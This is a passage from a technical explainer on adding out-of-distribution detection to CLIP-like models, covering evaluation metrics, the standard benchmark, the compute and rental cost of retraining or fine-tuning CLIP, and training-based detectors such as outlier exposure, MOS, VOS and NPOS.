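# Adding out-of-distribution detection to CLIP and similar models: the cost of retraining and the alternatives

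## What CLIP does and what it means to detect an unfamiliar image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. People use it mostly to sort images into categories that they describe in words, without training a new classifier for each set of categories. Used this way, it gives every image one of the names on the user's list, even when none of them fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching the images that fit none, so that a person or another system can deal with them. The task is older than CLIP. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. The usual examples of why the task matters are self-driving cars that encounter an obstacle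 of an unlisted kind and medical systems that encounter an unlisted disease.

### Two encoders and one training objective

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the widely used CLIP-B/16), and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same size. The model scales both embeddings to vectors of length 1, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, which is higher when the image and text match better.

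The training data were 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Nobody sorted these images into categories; the captions were the only supervision. At every training step the model receives a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Of these N × N combinations, N are real pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers the rest. With v for image embeddings and t for text embeddings, the quantity to minimise is

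$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i, out of N captions. The right fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i, out of N images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. It is learned during training, starting at 0.07 with a lower limit of 0.01.

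Radford and colleagues had first trained the model to predict the exact words of each caption. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occur, in any order. Replacing word prediction with the matching task improved efficiency by a further factor of four.

### Classifying with nothing but names

To classify images, the user writes down the class names and puts each into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds these sentences once. For each new image, the image encoder produces one embedding, and the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it is the answer. A softmax, the same fraction as in the training objective but with the K class names in place of the batch, turns the similarities into probabilities:

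$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{v\cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images of the task. The best CLIP model in the original paper reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy depends somewhat on the wording of the text. For example, ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a machine and another for the crane that is a bird, so the word alone is ambiguous. The template above added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Neither adds any computation per image, since the text embeddings are computed in advance.

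The softmax denominator includes only the listed classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, give the example of a tree that the model classifies as a bird. If the listed classes are sparrow, owl and heron, a photo of an oak might have similarities of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.18 with them. These numbers are invented but realistic, since Ming and colleagues observed that CLIP's similarities nearly always fall between 0.1 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives owl 67%, heron 24% and sparrow 9%, so a user who sees only these probabilities would think the model was fairly confident that the photo shows an owl.

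If we add "tree" to the list, with a similarity of 0.28, it gets more than 99.9% of the probability. CLIP could already recognise the oak, but the original list had no label for it.

### Out of distribution means off the list

That example also shows why the older definitions of OOD do not carry over to CLIP. For a conventional classifier, an OOD image is one from a different distribution than the training data, or one to which the model cannot generalise. CLIP saw oaks in pre-training, almost certainly thousands of them, and generalises to them well. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task by the class names the user provides, and an image is OOD if it belongs to none of those classes. Ming and colleagues had defined OOD the same way two years earlier and stated explicitly that the definition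 does not depend on the pre-training data.

So whether a photo is OOD depends on the task. The oak is OOD for the list of birds but belongs to a known class for a list of trees. A picture of a sparrow in an oak would belong to a known class for both lists, but the definition doesn't cover this case because it gives each image one true label.

The definition depends on what the image shows, not on its quality. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with "dog" on its list, because the correct label is still available. Medical researchers often define it differently, because a change of patient group or scanner can make a diagnosis unreliable even when the correct label is on the list. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026), which builds detectors on medical models related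 to CLIP, includes chest X-rays of children among its OOD images when the known classes come from a dataset of normal and pneumonia X-rays. Comparing results from the two literatures therefore requires checking which definition applies.

Some OOD images are also harder to detect than others. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues treated photos of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits or textures as far-OOD. ImageNet has a thousand classes, which makes resemblance hard to judge by meaning, so they grouped the test sets for ImageNet by how poorly existing detectors performed on them.

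### Score, threshold and two measures of error

A detector computes one number per image, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the image and reports the most similar class; otherwise it flags the image as OOD. Despite its name, the score is high for images that look like a known class. The usual choice of λ accepts 95% of known-class images. Finding this value requires a sample of those images, even when the score itself requires only class names. It doesn't require any OOD images.

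The ten photos below, with invented scores, show how researchers grade a detector for the three birds.

| Photo | On the list? | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow on a fence | yes | 0.92 |
| Heron | yes | 0.85 |
| Owl | yes | 0.78 |
| Sparrow in flight | yes | 0.73 |
| Bat | no | 0.70 |
| Toy kite | no | 0.48 |
| Owl behind leaves | yes | 0.41 |
| Oak | no | 0.33 |
| Lorry | no | 0.25 |
| Brick wall | no | 0.12 |

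FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of the known-class images. With only five birds, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.41. The detector then also accepts the bat and the kite, two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random OOD image. Of the 25 pairs of a bird and a non-bird, two are in the wrong order because the owl behind leaves scores below the bat and the kite, so AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50%.

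Without the one awkward owl, FPR95 falls to zero and AUROC rises to 100%. No single photo has that much influence in a test with thousands of images, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the hardest known-class images, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs. The two metrics can therefore rank detectors differently. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better FPR95 for the detector CSP than for AdaNeg (17.51% against 18.92%), but a better AUROC for AdaNeg (96.66% against 95.76%).

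A threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images flags one in twenty of them, so a system that receives 10,000 genuine bird photos a day produces about 500 false alarms. FPR95 does not always mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so FPR95 as they word it is the share of known-class images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the ten photos that is 20%, because catching the bat also means flagging the owl behind leaves. AUROC is 92% under either definition.

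### The standard test

Most papers on CLIP and OOD detection report results on a test that Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled. The known classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, represented by its 50,000 validation images. The OOD images come from four other collections, from which Huang and Li selected material that does not overlap with ImageNet:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 photos of 110 kinds of plant
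- SUN: 10,000 photos of 50 nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs
- Places: 10,000 photos from 50 categories of another scene collection
- Textures: all 5,640 images of a collection of surface patterns

The main figure is the unweighted average over the four sets, so each Textures image counts nearly twice as much as an image from any other set.

Huang and Li wanted a test with many classes because the detectors of the time performed poorly with them. One common baseline accepted 17.34% of OOD images (FPR95) when the classifier had 50 ImageNet classes, and 76.94% when it had all 1,000. Huang and Li's method lowered the average FPR95 across four OOD test sets to 39.97%. In 2026, Hu and colleagues reached 12.79% on the same four sets with CLIP-B/16 and no labelled images, although their detector learns from the unlabelled images it receives during the test. Their results ranged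 from 0.50% on iNaturalist to 28.55% on Places. Miyai and colleagues caution that the four sets differ greatly in meaning from ImageNet's categories, which may make the test easier than real use.

### How much to train

Methods for detecting unfamiliar images with CLIP range from those that need a lot of training to those that need none. They also differ in what the user must supply and how much access to the model they require.

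| What gets trained | What the user supplies | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, from scratch | Hundreds of millions of captioned images | Full; the user builds the model |
| The image encoder's weights (fine-tuning) | Labelled images of the known classes | Weights |
| One layer on top of a frozen encoder (linear probe) | Labelled images of the known classes | Image embeddings |
| A few prompt vectors | Commonly 1 to 16 labelled images per class | Image embeddings, and the text encoder's weights to pass gradients through |
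| Nothing | Class names; for some methods also a word list, live images or a few labelled ones | Usually embeddings, sometimes patch features |

Training CLIP from scratch takes the most computation. Its largest ResNet version took 18 days on 592 graphics processors. A linear probe takes far less because it trains only a final classification layer and leaves the encoder unchanged. Huang and Li used a linear probe for their main results, with an image model other than CLIP. Prompt learning, as Li and colleagues describe it, replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a" with a few vectors that training adjusts. Both encoders stay frozen, and the class name stays at the end of the prompt.

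Some methods fit more than one of these rows. CLIPN (2023) adds a second text encoder that learns to represent "no", as in "not a photo of a dog". Its developers trained that encoder once on a public set of captioned images, and users can apply it to a new list of classes without further training. Miyai and colleagues classify it as zero-shot detection because they define "zero-shot" to mean only that the method uses no images of the known classes. Under this definition, a zero-shot detector may still have required training.

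A "post hoc" method works on an already trained model without changing its weights. "Plug-and-play" is a looser term for the same idea, adding a detector to a model already in use without changing the model's embeddings. With CLIP, the detector can also handle new tasks without retraining. Ming and colleagues point out that a conventional detector is tied to one classifier, so each new list of classes requires training and storing another model, whereas a detector that uses only CLIP's embeddings needs just the new class names.

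A method described by either phrase may still rely on a model trained for the task. Many well-known post hoc scores predate CLIP and, as Islam and colleagues note, typically work on the representations of supervised classifiers. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest class probability that a classifier outputs, and the energy score combines all of its raw outputs into one number. Both take a fraction of a second to compute, but they require a classifier. To apply MSP to CLIP, Ming and colleagues first trained a linear probe on labelled ImageNet images.

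Hu and colleagues therefore list MSP among the methods that require training or fine-tuning. In their comparison, the energy score averages an FPR95 of 39.89% on a model trained on the known classes and 82.21% on CLIP without that training. The formula is the same, so the difference of more than 40 points comes from the training, which the label "post hoc" doesn't reflect.

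## What training a CLIP model again costs

The most direct way to give CLIP an out-of-distribution detector would be to retrain the whole model for that purpose. Whether this is affordable depends on the method. Published training runs range from about a hundred GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) to more than 250,000, and the runs that used the fewest GPU-hours are recent.

### What the large runs took

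OpenAI trained eight CLIP models. Five use a ResNet, an older type of image network, as the image encoder. The other three use a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In the name ViT-L/14, "L" stands for large and 14 is the patch width in pixels. Radford and colleagues report that their largest ViT took 12 days to train on 256 V100 GPUs, or 73,728 GPU-hours. Their largest ResNet took 18 days and 255,744 GPU-hours.

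OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduced CLIP's training on public data, has published a fuller record. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont et al., 2023) lists the GPU-hours and electricity for 29 training runs on A100s, the processor generation after the V100. The longest ViT-L/14 run on the largest dataset took 122,509 GPU-hours and 42.9 megawatt-hours. ViT-H/14, which has 986 million parameters to ViT-L/14's 428 million, took 229,665 GPU-hours and 80.4 megawatt-hours. Together, the 29 runs took 1.06 million GPU-hours and 370 megawatt-hours. ViT-B/16, the small model that many OOD papers use, took only 10,736 GPU-hours for a run about as long as OpenAI's.

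The electricity comes to 0.35 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour in every run. That is roughly what a single A100 uses, so the figure probably excludes cooling and the rest of the machine.

### Why it takes so long

Training takes so much compute mainly because of the number of examples. Training OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 took about 34 billion image-caption pairs, or some 16 passes through a dataset of about two billion. OpenAI trained its models with 32 passes through 400 million pairs, 12.8 billion in all. Beaumont (2022) reports in *Large Scale OpenCLIP* that one A100 processes 42 pairs per second when training ViT-H/14. At that rate, 34 billion pairs take about 225,000 GPU-hours, close to the actual figure.

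Training also needs many processors at the same time, because CLIP's training objective works best with large batches. Its denominator is a sum that would ideally cover every caption in the dataset, but in practice covers only those in the current batch. Wei, Lin and Yang (2025) explain in *NeuCLIP* that the gradient divides by this estimated sum, so errors from a small batch do not average out, and the usual remedy is a very large batch. Most of the OpenCLIP runs used 79,000 to 90,000 pairs per batch, more than twice OpenAI's number. For ViT-H/14, each A100 handled 96 pairs, so every step used 824 A100s.

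Somewhat smaller batches give similar accuracy. When Cherti and colleagues compared batches of 32,000 to 45,000 with batches of 64,000 to 88,000, ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. They chose the larger batches mainly to use more processors.

A large batch also takes a lot of memory. The similarities between 32,768 images and 32,768 captions fill about 4 GB, and each processor would need its own copy. With a batch of 88,000, the table would take up about 31 GB of an A100's 40 GB. OpenAI and OpenCLIP avoided this by splitting, or "sharding," the table. Each processor compares only its own images with all the captions, and its own captions with all the images. For a processor with 256 pairs in a batch of 32,768, that takes 64 MB, and the gradients are the same as with the full table. The processors must still exchange their embeddings at every step. In the OpenCLIP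 tests with ViT-L/14, 1,024 processors ran at about 84% of the speed expected from perfect scaling up from four.

Training runs can also fail. If one of the 824 processors freezes, all the others wait for it, so Beaumont wrote a separate program to find the bad ones. A worse problem appeared about halfway through the runs for the three largest models, when the training loss began to rise and did not come back down. Lower learning rates, gradient clipping and changes to the architecture had little or no effect. Switching to bfloat16, a number format that uses the same 16 bits as the earlier one but covers a much wider range of magnitudes, fixed the problem. While looking for the fix, the team cut the planned training of its largest model, ViT-g/14, to about a third.

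The total of 1.06 million GPU-hours leaves out at least some of this experimentation. Beaumont mentions a shortened ViT-g/14 run that reached 68% accuracy on ImageNet in 10,000 GPU-hours, but the list of 29 runs does not include it. Anyone budgeting for one successful run should expect to pay for some unsuccessful ones.

### Where the images come from

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original training exactly, because the 400 million pairs are private, but the method for collecting them is public. Radford and colleagues looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, mostly common words and article titles from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term.

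The best-known public substitute is LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION. *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (LAION, 2023) explains that the dataset consists of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, not the images themselves. LAION published that notice in response to a Stanford University study that found some links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. It then worked with child-protection organisations to produce a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION removed 2,236 links and kept 5.5 billion pairs.

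The original dataset is now hard to use legitimately. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, disabled a copy of it and sends visitors to the cleaned version, which is open to anyone who accepts LAION's conditions and shares contact details. The stricter "research-safe" edition has 2.1 billion English pairs, 2.06 billion in other languages and 1.19 billion with no identified language.

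*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) lists the other public collections, of which DataComp-1B is the largest at 1.4 billion English image-text pairs. The paper also adds 300 million video frames with machine-written captions, and the frames look different from ordinary web photos.

Some of the links in these datasets stop working over time, though. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, could download only 298 million of the roughly 400 million images in an earlier LAION dataset, and 130 million of the 192 million they wanted from DataComp. Two teams that download the same dataset in different years therefore train on different sets of images.

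### Much cheaper training

A CLIP model can be trained for less than the OpenCLIP runs cost. Li, Wang and Xie (2023), in *CLIPA-v2*, trained a ViT-H/14 to 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in 5,920 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $9,324. They estimated that OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which reached 78.0%, took 216,712 GPU-hours and cost $247,864. These estimates imply different hourly prices, about $1.14 for OpenCLIP's run and $1.575 for their own, so it is fairer to compare GPU-hours, of which their run used about 37 times fewer.

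The saving comes from using very small images for most of the training. ViT-H/14 splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches. Li, Wang and Xie shrank the images to 70 × 70 pixels, which leaves 25 patches, and their method also shortens the captions. The model trained on 12.8 billion of these pairs, then on 512 million pairs at full resolution with a random 30% of the patches left out. In all, its image encoder processed about 0.4 trillion patches, compared with about 8 trillion for 32 billion full-size images.

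Larger models lose less accuracy from short sequences, so the method works best where training takes the most compute. When Li, Wang and Xie left out half the patches in the final stage, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for a small Vision Transformer but by only 0.4 for ViT-H/14. In one of Liang and colleagues' runs, the short final stage raised accuracy from 67.5% to 71.3% and took 27 of the 163 GPU-hours.

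Part of the improvement over OpenCLIP comes from switching to a better dataset, DataComp-1B. On the LAION data that OpenCLIP used, a longer version of the low-compute recipe reached 79.1% in 8,640 GPU-hours, about 25 times fewer than OpenCLIP's training took. A larger OpenCLIP model was still better at matching images with full captions, which Li, Wang and Xie attribute to the difference in training data.

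Liang and colleagues took the cost down further in 2026 by choosing which images to show. Web collections contain enormous numbers of some subjects and very few of others. The team used an existing image model to sort the pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar content, and merged clusters that were nearly the same. Before each pass through the data, they drew a fresh selection, with the number of images from cluster i set to

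$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} c_j^{\alpha}}\cdot T$$

c is the size of a cluster and T is the total number of images selected, which they set to half the dataset. With α = 1, every image has the same chance of selection, and with α = 0, every cluster contributes equally. They used 0.2, so a cluster of a million sea views contributes about four times as many images as a cluster of a thousand pictures of something rare. In a small test, ImageNet accuracy was 33.8% with α = 1, 38.5% with α = 0 and 39.2% with α = 0.2.

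Their longest run took 299 GPU-hours, plus 24 for sorting the images, and produced a ViT-B/16 with 72.6% accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 68.3%, and OpenCLIP's has 67.1% after 10,736 GPU-hours. The gain over OpenAI's model was larger on a test of 290 rare categories, where the new model scored 52.0% and OpenAI's scored 37.9%.

Liang and colleagues put the cost at about 3% of full-scale training. This is too low, because they used H100 processors, which are faster and more expensive than the A100s behind OpenCLIP's figure. The best result also depends on older models, since another trained CLIP-type model had filtered its 130 million images, and LAION itself used OpenAI's CLIP to select its pairs. The low cost therefore applies only to someone who already has a CLIP-type model to clean the data.

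### The bill at 2026 prices

Cheaper hardware has contributed little. Li, Wang and Xie assumed $1.575 an hour for an A100 in 2023. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives one marketplace's October 2026 rates as $1.35 to $1.38 for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives almost the same H100 price for actual rentals, but a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The newest processors cost far more. The B200 was $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and H100 prices rose in the same week.

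The table multiplies the published GPU-hours by $1.38 for an A100 and $2.74 for an H100.

| Model | Pairs seen | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | GPU-hours | Rent in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 13 billion | 67.1% | 10,736 (A100) | $15,000 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 75.2% | 122,509 (A100) | $169,000 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 78.0% | 229,665 (A100) | $317,000 |
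| CLIPA-v2 ViT-H/14 | 13 billion | 81.1% | 5,920 (A100) | $8,200 |
| Liang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 | 2.7 billion | 72.6% | 323 (H100) | $900 |

By the same arithmetic, all 29 OpenCLIP runs would cost about $1.5 million. The A100 figures use list prices for one or two processors, and hundreds connected by a fast network may cost more per processor. The rent also doesn't cover failed attempts, storage, or staff. For LAION's 2.1 billion English pairs, the links and captions take up 467 GB, not counting the images.

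Still, for a ViT-B/16 these extras probably now cost more than the computing. Cost was a sufficient reason not to retrain CLIP in 2022, but it no longer is for the smaller models.

### What would the new model learn?

A better reason not to retrain CLIP holds whatever retraining costs. Whether an image is OOD depends on the user's list of classes, which doesn't exist during pre-training. The oak photo is OOD for someone who sorts birds but not for someone who sorts trees, so no label attached in advance would be right for both. A model that learned to reject oaks would be worse for the person who sorts trees.

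The cheaper runs above all produce a model that classifies more accurately, but it still gives every image one of the listed names.

The standard pre-training objective doesn't directly teach the more general skill of recognising when no text fits an image. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step amounts to a classification task with 32,768 classes and one image per class. The correct caption is always among them, so "none of these" is never the right answer. A trainer could remove some of the correct captions, but this may add little, because the model already learns to score an image low against the thousands of captions that belong to other images.

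A more promising change is to judge every pair separately. Wei and colleagues describe SigLIP, a 2023 method that replaces the softmax with a yes-or-no judgment of whether each image and caption belong together. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so an image can match nothing at all. Training this way requires no class list, which makes it the best candidate for a change to pre-training. In Wei and colleagues' largest comparison, SigLIP and the standard objective both scored 56.3% on 38 general tasks, so a model trained this way need not be worse at its ordinary work.

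Even then, what counts as OOD can't be decided until the user supplies the names. Suppose the list contains "dog" and the photo shows a wolf. A partial match is a sensible result, and whether to accept the photo depends on what the user is doing and which mistakes matter. Someone still has to choose a score and a threshold for that list. Models of this kind also already exist, and the OpenCLIP software includes the method, so someone who wants one can try switching models before training a new one. Representing "no" is also a general skill, and CLIP's text side can be taught it without a new image encoder.

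The argument is weaker for a user whose list is fixed, such as a factory that checks for the same forty defects every year, because that user knows at training time what is on the list and what isn't. But such a user doesn't need to train from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing model on the forty classes uses the same knowledge and keeps what the model has already learned.

Retraining makes most sense when existing models perform poorly on the subject. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on satellite images, tumours in tissue samples and German traffic signs. More web data does not necessarily help with these. Liang and colleagues' best model beats OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 4.3 points on ImageNet, but scores lower on one set of satellite images (44.2% against 55.9%) and on the traffic signs (41.5% against 43.4%). A team in such a field would need a very large number of its own captioned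 images, which would likely cost far more than $900 to collect.

### Who can still not do it

Universities used to depend on exceptional computing resources to train CLIP models. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 was trained on a German national supercomputer with 3,744 A100s, and the company Stability AI provided the processors for the two larger models. By 2026, Liang and colleagues, at two Dutch universities, needed two machines with four H100s each for about 40 hours. Wei and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on up to a billion image-text pairs with eight H100s, through a publicly funded American programme. Their method adds a small network that predicts the denominator of the training objective, which let them use small batches of 5,120. It scored 57.3% on the 38 tasks, compared with 56.3% for standard training with the same batch size.

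So a university group or a small firm with an experienced engineer can now train a model of the size that most OOD papers use, and perhaps a ViT-H/14 if it follows the CLIPA-v2 recipe. Full-scale training, with hundreds of processors working together for days and a six-figure bill, is still out of reach for them, though large companies and national computing centres can afford it.

If a company offers its model only through an online service, customers receive embeddings but have no access to the weights, so they cannot retrain the model, whatever their budget. They can train a different model instead. Replacing a model also has a cost that the table leaves out. Embeddings from two separately trained models are not comparable, so the owner of an image archive has to run every picture through the new encoder.

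Those who mainly want a stronger model can usually download one. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) presents an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters that handles images, video and text in many languages. In a comparison with 13 other open models, it came first at retrieving images and videos and second at classifying them, behind models 1.7 to 2 times its size. It is free to download, but like the others it needs an added out-of-distribution detector.

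## What fine-tuning the model costs, and what it can damage

Fine-tuning trains an existing CLIP model further on data for one task, and it takes little computing. Whether the tuned model can still detect unfamiliar images depends on which weights the training changes and which OOD score the detector uses.

### A few hundred GPU-hours

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* gives OpenCLIP's recipe for fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is 50 passes through the 1.28 million labelled images, or 64 million images in all. The longest pre-training run for ViT-L/14 used about 34 billion images, roughly 530 times as many, and took 122,509 GPU-hours. At the same speed, fine-tuning would take an estimated 230 GPU-hours on A100s.

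Published runs suggest that this estimate is low. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on about 110,000 captioned photos. Five passes through the data on a single A100 took 2.5 hours for ViT-B/16 and 8.8 hours for ViT-L/14. Their ViT-L/14 processed about 17 pairs per second, against 77 per GPU in OpenCLIP's run. At 17 pairs per second, 50 passes through ImageNet would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Small runs probably use the GPU less efficiently.

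Two other teams report larger training runs. Qu and Xie (2025) tuned a ViT-B/32, the smallest of these models, for ten passes over ImageNet in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-L/14 on images with several captions each in *Text as Partial Constraint*. The table's costs for all these runs are based on $1.38 per A100-hour, the autumn 2026 rate used above.

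| Run | Data | Hardware | GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Huang and Tian, ViT-B/16 | 5 passes, 110,000 pairs | 1 A100 | 2.5 | $3 |
| Li, Huang and Tian, ViT-L/14 | 5 passes, 110,000 pairs | 1 A100 | 8.8 | $12 |
| Qu and Xie, ViT-B/32 | 10 passes, ImageNet | 4 A100s | 28 | $39 |
| Yu and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 160,000 steps | 8 A100s | 248 | $340 |
| Estimate, ViT-L/14 | 50 passes, ImageNet | A100s | 230 to 1,000 | $320 to $1,400 |

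As with pre-training, the final run accounts for only part of the computing. Yu and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper took 2,800 to 3,200 GPU-hours, more than ten times as many as their main training run.

In return, the model classifies much better. Fine-tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 from 75.2% to 87.3%. But, as in pre-training, every training image has a right answer among the options, so training doesn't reward the model for being unsure about an image that matches none of them, such as an oak when no class covers oaks.

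### Teaching a classifier to reject

Researchers have developed several ways to train a model to recognize unfamiliar images. Most predate the use of CLIP for this task, and they differ mainly in where their examples of such images come from.

The most direct is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The user collects a set of images that show none of the known classes and mixes them into the training. For a labelled image x with class y, the model learns to give the right answer, as usual. For an outlier x′, it learns to spread its probability evenly over all K classes:

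$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\right]$$

The second term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K, and λ sets the term's weight. With the list of sparrow, owl and heron, the ideal output for the oak is 33% for each class, whereas CLIP without fine-tuning gave owl 67% in the earlier example. The highest class probability then works as an OOD score. The method's weakness is the outlier set, because the user has to guess what kinds of unfamiliar images will turn up and make sure that none of the outliers shows a listed class.

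MOS, the method that Huang and Li published together with the standard test, needs no outliers. It divides the known classes into groups of related ones and adds an extra class named "others" to each group. For a photo of a sparrow, the right answer is "sparrow" in the group that contains the birds and "others" in every other group. The known classes therefore serve as one another's outliers. A photo that belongs nowhere should get a high probability of "others" in all groups, so the detector takes the lowest of these probabilities and reverses its sign:

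$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x)=-\min_{g}\,p_g(\text{others}\mid x)$$

VOS and NPOS also need no outlier images, because they generate artificial outliers as embeddings. In *VOS* (2022), Du, Wang and colleagues model each known class's embeddings as a Gaussian centered on the class average. They draw random points from each Gaussian and keep the least likely ones, which lie at its edge. An extra loss term then trains the network to give real and artificial embeddings clearly different energy scores.

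But the embeddings of a real class may not form a bell-shaped cloud, and *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) doesn't assume that they do. NPOS measures how far each training embedding is from its nearest neighbours and treats the most isolated ones as the boundary of the known classes. It adds random noise to those boundary points, keeps the resulting points that are farthest from real data, and trains the model to separate them from the known classes.

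| Method | Inputs | Access to the model | Set-up | Added cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Labelled images and outlier images | Weights | A fine-tuning run with outliers in every step | None |
| MOS | Labelled images and a grouping of the classes | Embeddings to train a final layer, weights to go deeper | A training run | A few extra outputs |
| VOS | Labelled images | Weights | A fine-tuning run, plus statistics for each class | Almost none |
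| NPOS | Labelled images | Weights | A fine-tuning run, plus nearest-neighbour searches | Almost none, or a search through stored embeddings if the detector scores by distance |

A more recent approach generates outlier images. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) pairs each generated image with a real image of a known class and trains CLIP on both, using words for things outside the known classes as extra text. It freezes the image encoder and updates only the projection layer, the matrix that turns the encoder's output into the final embedding. In a ViT-B/16, this matrix is 768 by 512, or about 0.4 million of the model's 150 million parameters. The user needs labelled images, an image generator and access to that one layer. At the 4.7 seconds per image that Qu and Xie report for one generator, generating 10,000 outliers takes only about 13 GPU-hours.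 Encoding an image takes the same compute as before.

### Trained models against CLIP as it comes

Ming and colleagues compared trained detectors with a zero-shot one in 2022. Their zero-shot score, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the names of the known classes. One of the trained rivals came from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), in which Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned whole Vision Transformers. These are the averages over the four standard test sets, with ImageNet-1k as the known classes:

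| Detector | Training on ImageNet | FPR95 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS, on the image model BiT | Yes | 39.97% | 75.16% |
| Fort and colleagues' method, ViT-L | Whole model | 43.65% | 84.05% |
| CLIP-L with MSP | Linear probe | 53.71% | 84.12% |
| CLIP-L with the energy score | Linear probe | 29.42% | 84.12% |
| CLIP-L with MCM | None | 38.17% | 73.28% |

A model with no training on the task matched or beat models with a lot of it, which was striking at the time. But the table provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning harms CLIP. BiT and the ViT-L learned from labelled photos and never had CLIP's pre-training, so the first two rows differ from the last in much more than fine-tuning.

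In the CLIP rows, the same linear probe, with the same accuracy, does worse than zero-shot CLIP when it uses MSP and clearly better when it uses the energy score. The choice of score changes the result by 24 points, more than any other difference in the table. Hu and colleagues reached 12.79% in 2026, which is better than all of these results.

### How the damage happens

*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a risk of changing the encoder. Fine-tuning often starts with a randomly initialized final layer, so the first training steps change the encoder to suit a bad final layer, but only for the kinds of image in the training set. The embeddings of other images don't change in the same way, so they no longer fit the final layer that training produces.

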